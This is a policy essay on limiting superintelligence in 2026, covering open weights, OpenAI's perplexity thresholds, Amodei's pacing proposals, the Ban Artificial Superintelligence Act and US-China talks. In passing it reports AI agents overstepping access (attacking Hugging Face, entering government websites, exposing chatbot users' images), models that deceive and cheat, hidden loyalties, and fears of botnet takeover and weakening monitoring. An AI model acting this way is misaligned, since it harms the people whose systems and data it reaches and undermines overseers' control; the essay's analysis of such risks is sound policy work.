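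Limits on training make weight security more important. While everyone is free to train, a thief who steals the best model may gain only the few months that open-weight developers would have taken to catch up. If governments limit large training runs, those developers can no longer catch up so easily, and a stolen model might keep its value for years.

Open-weight developers may also slow down without a ban, because they need chips and some of their progress may come from the methods and model outputs of leading companies. The 2026 lag is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an agreement restricted access to all three, but it shows how little time companies can gain by closing only their own weights.

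### The case for open weights

Open weights let researchers examine and alter a model without asking its developer. Even in an Anthropic project, Chen and colleagues used small open-weight models for their alignment experiments. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sharing confidential data with its developer, an advantage that NTIA, a US Department of Commerce agency, has noted. Smaller companies can also adapt an open-weight model and compete with its developer.

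Supporters also argue that open weights spread power. AI 2040's own supplement explains that subscribers have little control over a model because the company can make the model refuse their requests or train it to have hidden loyalties, and a government can secretly order the company to do either. In a crisis, the company or the government has the real power. The American limit of June 2026 gave foreign customers a reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw.

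The main reply is that openness also removes control over dangerous users. NTIA points out that a developer is less able to monitor how people use a model once they run it themselves. The agency adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal orders to take them down may have some effect. Hardware needs also weaken the argument about power, because a human-level model may need so many chips that a rich company with its own data centers gains far more from a release than an ordinary citizen does.

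AI 2040 would give researchers most of what they want from open weights. Members of the public could buy time in the research data centers and experiment on unfinished models. The training records could also reveal hidden loyalties that might be hard to find in the weights alone. But users would still need permission from the companies and two governments to run the model, so the proposal addresses the research argument for open weights better than the argument about power.

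The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered approach that allows openness where developers and public institutions can manage the risks. Most existing uses of open weights could probably continue under such a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at expert-level virology, which could still let a company release a model that excels at AI research but knows little about viruses. A long delay to superintelligence would need a separate limit on the ability to do AI research. Governments would have to set this limit well below the dangerous level, because people could keep improving a released model for as long as the delay lasted.

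## Limits proposed by AI companies and their staff in 2026

In late 2026, the companies closest to building superintelligence began to propose limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made people lose control of their future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published legislative proposals a few hours earlier. Both companies want to keep developing more capable models, so the effect of the limits depends heavily on where they would be set and who would enforce them.

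### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. They also propose a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. If every laboratory followed the same rule, one that stopped to improve its monitoring would not fall behind.

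In AI 2040, governments allow superintelligence once people can prove that the alignment method works. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even then, because people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. For example, an AI adviser whose developers made no mistakes could give a government excellent advice that no official can understand. The officials could still reject the advice, but they would never have a reason to, and after some years the adviser would in effect be governing.

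A perfectly aligned adviser might notice the problem and hold back, if people want it to. But people would then depend on its goodwill, as they would with the AI systems that control nuclear weapons in AI 2040.

"Relative to people" also needs a definition. Human capabilities might grow through education, medicine, or the use of better AI. If the comparison is with people who use AI, every improvement in AI raises the limit.

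Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they also give governments no specific role. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

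OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had been more specific about enforcement. It proposed an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and restrict any project above a certain size. It also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Testers give the model a text it has not seen in training and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

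perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of the perplexity, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4. The table lists scores that Pachocki gives for OpenAI's own code. The third column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

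| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki believes that most new abilities come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later training mainly brings them out. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between scores of 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. AI could also produce many better pretraining methods in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score they will not go below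 until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He set no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which become looser as researchers find more efficient methods. A perplexity limit applies to the resulting model however little compute it took. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus making much the same point in a personal capacity. But inspectors can estimate the FLOP of a planned run before it starts. To enforce a perplexity limit, they would have to test the model during training, on text the developer had not seen.

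Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, as Pachocki concedes. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token with probability 0.25, while another splits it into two tokens with probability 0.5 each. Both give the whole word a probability of 0.25, but the first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 2. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte of text instead. Both models would then get the same score, because each uses two bits for the word's twelve letters.

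The choice of test text still affects the result, whichever unit is used. A model trained on more code will probably predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no more capable at anything else. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

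A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses the gains from longer reasoning. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed every OpenAI reasoning model up to GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the scores.

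Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is unpredictable. If it were, hypothetically, 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would cover about an eighth of the remaining distance, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would cover half. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger jumps in intelligence. Developers would therefore need to set the thresholds closer together as scores fell, but they would not know the right spacing.

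OpenAI proposes to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which would have to measure the gains from reasoning that perplexity misses. Perplexity is therefore useful as an early warning, but too easy to get around as the only limit. It also cannot measure how far a model's abilities exceed people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

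Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. Kokotajlo is not sure that ten years would be enough to solve alignment.

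The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's proposal has the same problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

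In July, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei later adopted the phrase as the goal of his plan and linked to the letter. His essay appeared days after Anthropic researchers warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

Employees have some power over a company because its rivals want to hire them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure may help spread evaluations and safety reports, but it is less likely to make companies adopt a long delay, since staff who want to work on the best models may prefer a company that keeps training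 new ones.

### The rules Amodei wants in law

In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and automated AI research. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the main details:

1. Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
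2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help to improve future models.
5. If a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the authorities can block its training or use.

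The last rule resembles OpenAI's thresholds, except that the law would impose it. None of the five sets a limit on how far AI may eventually surpass people.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. As long as a model takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes a modest difference. If AI systems could build their successors in days, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit them to about 26.

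The rule needs a definition of a new model, because otherwise a company could improve one system in many small steps and claim that no version was new. The previous model could also continue its research during the wait. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, so somebody would have to decide whether a better way to train honest models is safety or capability research.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the rules but thinks companies could get around several of them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and expects that companies could treat the proposed risk assessments as a similar formality. He also says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access they promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

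Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that safety experts do not expect the proposals to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first if others paused, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. A verified agreement with China would answer only his first argument. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and asks how Anthropic would know if it could no longer build AI safely.

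### What the companies have done on their own

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

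Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and InfoCom reports that more than 100 others will do the same.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period of only 14 days. Amodei says that even this prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that the company may lengthen it. The period is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants in law because Anthropic would be waiting alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports him as saying that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose all of it by waiting 90 days alone, but only about a sixth by waiting 14.

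The delay from each of these measures is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. A company would have to delay about nine models by six weeks each to gain a year. With a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, gaining a year would take four to six generations, if each were delayed by the full wait.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security because its systems had already caused problems. According to TechCrunch's reporting, summarised by InfoCom, an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task, which exposed users' images, and OpenAI's agents had entered government websites without permission. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they could not tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

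Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that the pause was temporary and that OpenAI announced more powerful models in the following months. A company can reasonably resume once it has fixed a problem, but OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was fixed. Its proposed standards would not leave that decision to a single company.

Rivals kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google continues while Anthropic waits, Anthropic's delay makes its own next model safer but does little to slow the industry.

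### How far to trust a company's promise

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception applies when companies are at similar stages of development, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic's later delay shows that it may still stop voluntarily, but other companies and governments cannot rely on it to do so.

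An earlier change followed a similar pattern. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully meeting that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Companies need to update rules they wrote before they understood the technology, but a long delay between partners requires rules that neither can change alone.

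Critics also see commercial motives. In September, one reading of Amodei's first essay was that it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. In its prospectus, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the training delay, and the shares rose about 9% that day. Investors may have liked the delay or been reacting to something else, but the delay clearly did not alarm them.

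OpenAI had its own reasons to look responsible. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI about a week before Pachocki's essay, alleging that the company knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that strict rules for leading laboratories would protect the companies that can afford many lawyers, because those companies would help write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. This second objection applies to every plan that gives governments power over training.

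Critics have long accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to help his business. In 2025 he told CBS News that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of what he said. In his second essay, he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI can likewise point to its pause and to perplexity figures that competitors can now use to judge its progress. These sacrifices are evidence of some sincerity, though outsiders cannot calculate what either company lost.

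Amodei's best answer to doubts about his sincerity is that people should not have to rely on it. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules. He would also let American states adopt stricter rules than the federal government's.

A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with several congressional offices was less generous to the states. After it leaked, thezvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that it would override state safety laws without a strong enough federal standard in return. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company supports overriding state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that it would revise the text to make clear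 that states keep an important role. The draft also left out some of Amodei's ideas on pacing, which Cimino said were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

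## What governments have proposed and agreed in 2026

The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI want would bind their rivals only if governments enforced them. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress went further than either company by introducing a bill to ban superintelligence. The same week, the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington and agreed to talk about AI but did not agree to limit it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a bill in the United Kingdom also proposes a ban.

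### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American bill on 3 September and introduced it with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. A system that could design a virus to kill everyone would therefore count even if it performed worse than humans in most domains.

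MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the sponsors' first summary covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have permanently banned human-level AI. The version of 23 September covers an AI only if it exceeds human performance.

Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence would probably make human-level AI illegal too, because it also covers any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The first characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear,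 chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Human-level AI can do AI research, so the Act would stop development at about the same point as MIRI's draft treaty. It would also rule out the plans of Clymer and AI 2040, which rely on AI systems to finish the alignment work. Chen and colleagues automated AI research when they used agents to reduce deception and reward hacking, and a laboratory that kept such agents might break the law even if it used them only for safety.

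The ban applies to AI that a company uses only internally. This is an advantage over rules that begin when a company releases a product, because an unreleased model can still speed up work on its successor.

### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would. The sponsors wrote in their press release that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which might or might not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but a system that automates research is covered even if it doesn't make the research faster.

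The objection is strong. The bill counts anything that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor, and it uses the term recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it. A prosecutor could read "automate" as replacing a whole research staff, which would leave today's models legal, or as running a single experiment unaided, which would make most coding agents illegal. The ban on possession could also apply to people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

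Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a risk. An engineer who tested a model carefully and found none of the listed abilities would have a good defence, but one whose company publishes how much of its research is led by AI could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

The sponsors may want to ban some existing models. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. If the sponsors do want such a ban, supporters should defend the bill as a restriction on products people already use, which is harder to win support for than a ban on a technology nobody has built.

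### The threshold for the pause

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. The table compares this threshold with three others, including one from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress.

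| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | One-twentieth |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Half |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | 5 times |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | 50 times |

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer large. On 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, it takes

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds,

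or about 12 days. If the chips run at 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour each to rent, the run uses about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. The pause would therefore catch new models from every leading laboratory and from many smaller companies.

But it would not hold AI at the level of GPT-4, because training methods have improved. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, which would make methods about 47 times as efficient in September 2026 as in March 2023. At that rate, a training run just under the threshold could now produce a model as capable as one that would have taken almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, more than 20 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The 2025 bill allows for this by letting the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition.

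### The new department

The pause would have no fixed length and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Afterward, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientists would advise the department. The department's staff would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

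The length of the halt would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the department's head. A president who wanted faster AI could approve weak rules within months, while one who disliked the industry could prolong the halt by leaving the job vacant. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was mostly assembled from existing agencies. A department for AI would have much less to build on, and companies that pay far more would compete with it for people who can judge a safety case.

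Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes these terms as similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A court could also dissolve a company that broke the law and cancel its charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Prison may deter people whom liability would not, because executives can still be jailed if their company goes bankrupt and cannot pay for a catastrophe.

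The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, and would also coordinate with allies and use export controls. These tools may conflict, because China has long objected to American controls on chips, and tighter ones could make it less willing to negotiate. Tighter controls could also push China towards the enforced tie that AI 2040 describes.

### Supporters, opponents and the new Congress

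Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

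Sanders's office argued on 3 September that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay have since weakened that criticism, though each company set its own terms. Casar said no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

Some opponents share the sponsors' concern. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up within about six months, and a longer American pause would then leave a developer outside the department's control in the lead.

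Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose preparing to slow AI development without yet deciding to do so. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage any company that crossed one to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they worry that a public backlash could lead to badly reasoned laws. Their approach would not outlaw current products, but incentives may be too weak to sway a company that expects to win the race.

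The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Neither chamber had passed it by the elections. The bill lapses if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it. Even with a majority in both chambers, supporters would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto by President Trump.

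Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. This bill would avoid a new department and a list of six traits, but it would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement. The wide range in METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up suggests that any threshold would be hard to measure. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes that a joint committee of both chambers work on the problem. Such a committee would be easier to create than a ban but would not restrict anyone.

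### The White House accord and public opinion

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order that lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety.

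Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and a company can leave at any time. It also sets no limit on AI capability. It could still be useful if auditors gain real access and publish what they find, because directors who have read a bad audit cannot later claim ignorance.

Polls suggest the public would accept more regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. In another 2025 survey, for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its result deserves some caution, but the Gallup survey also found support for regulation.

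Both surveys predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, which probably haven't reduced public concern. But agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, and neither survey asked whether people would give up an AI system they use at work or accept that a Chinese company might get ahead. The answers would matter to a politician deciding how to vote on the Act.

Support for AI oversight also crosses party lines, which makes a narrow law more plausible than the party majorities alone would suggest. Sanders spoke at a September conference on AI that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also attended, and ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on AI oversight bills.

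### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. On 25 September, the United States announced that the meeting had resulted in a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day.

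The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, refers to AI in general and does not commit either side to discuss systems far beyond human ability. Three days before the announcement, Trump had told the United Nations that American documents would use "super" in place of "artificial", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

Later accounts are less firm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks in November, and at that month's meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, the two sides reportedly reached an understanding that humans should keep control of military decisions. Such accounts can show what a government is thinking, but they are much easier to abandon than a signed text.

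| Result | Basis | Limits AI development? | Provides verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Each government's own statement | No | No |
| Progress of the talks | Bessent's account | No | No |
| Human control of military decisions | Reports from the APEC meeting | No | No |

The understanding on military decisions builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is nearly impossible for outsiders to verify. Suppose an officer has ten seconds to approve each target an AI proposes, and approves every one. A human formally makes each decision, but the AI controls them in practice.

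It may also conflict with AI 2040, which would give AI systems the final say over a nuclear launch. The AI in that plan can refuse an order but does not start a war by itself. This is compatible with human control if the term only means that no weapon is fired without a human order, but not if it means that no machine may overrule a president.

### Can the two governments coordinate?

In public, Trump treats AI as a contest. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said his government would encourage superintelligence. AI 2040 asks the American president to accept a tie, but a leader who believes he is winning and sees little danger has no reason to do so.

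China's government has been more favourable to international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Chinese officials regularly call for AI to remain under human control. They also want China to develop AI quickly and have access to advanced chips. But China's general support for cooperation does not show that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

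The incident channel requires much less, and both governments benefit from it whoever is ahead. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached four other online services in July. If one of these had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. In a quick call, American officials could have explained that it was an accident and how to block the agents. Mistaking an accident for an attack would be even riskier under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on states to sabotage one another's dangerous projects.

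Supporters of these *confidence-building measures*, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons, regard them as a first step toward real limits. A good precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, less than two months before they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Regular meetings also let technical officials learn what the other side could accept before a crisis forces them to negotiate in a hurry.

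The first treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals came in 1972, nine years after the hotline between the two countries. At the same pace, the American and Chinese talks on AI that began in September 2026 would produce limits in 2035, five years after superintelligence arrives in AI 2040's scenario without an agreement. An earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no limits. A communication channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

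The talks so far suggest only that the two governments can cooperate when neither has to give anything up, but every plan that relies on a joint delay requires both to make concessions.

### How long agreements between rivals last

Any limits the United States and China agreed on would have to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's bases a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

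The nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016. Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018, after a new president took office. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later.

Inspectors did their job in both cases, but the agreements ended for political reasons. Two older treaties between Washington and Moscow, the ABM Treaty on missile defence and the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, lasted much longer.

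| Agreement | Time in effect | How it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 to 2002, 30 years | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988 to 2019, 31 years | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2011 to 2023, 12 years | Russia suspended its participation |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 2016 to 2018, 2.3 years | The United States withdrew |

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of examples matters. If agreements break down at a constant rate, the chance that one survives ten years is

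exp(−10 × breakdowns / total years in effect).

New START and the Iran agreement had two breakdowns in about 14 years, which implies a 25% chance of an agreement holding. All four agreements had four breakdowns in about 75 years, which implies a 59% chance. One of AI 2040's co-authors estimates about 50%, which is between the two. Neither calculation is strong evidence on its own, since four agreements are a tiny sample and AI may differ greatly from missiles.

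The United States withdrew in three of the four cases. This record suggests that American withdrawal deserves as much attention as Chinese cheating, which AI 2040 concentrates on. Chinese leaders who remember the Iran agreement may ask what they would gain by giving up a chance at superintelligence if the next American president could cancel the deal.

An interruption in inspections would also do more damage than it did under New START. Russia could not have transformed its arsenal during three years without inspections, because missiles and submarines take years to build. If training methods improved threefold each year, however, after three years without inspections each hidden chip would be as useful as 27 were at the start.

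### Verification without trust

Many supporters of an agreement between the United States and China say it does not require the two countries to trust each other. Steinhauser wants Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They also want it to extend the American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power.

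New START supports this argument. American and Russian officers counted each other's warheads for nine years while their governments spied on each other and, after 2014, the United States had sanctions on Russia. Because of the inspections, neither side had to trust the other's reports, but each still had to trust the other to stay in the treaty, and that kind of trust failed in 2018 and 2023.

AI 2040 proposes destroying new data centers if an agreement collapses, to make leaving it less attractive. Agreeing to this would be a very large step for two governments that have so far agreed on a dialogue and a way to report accidents.

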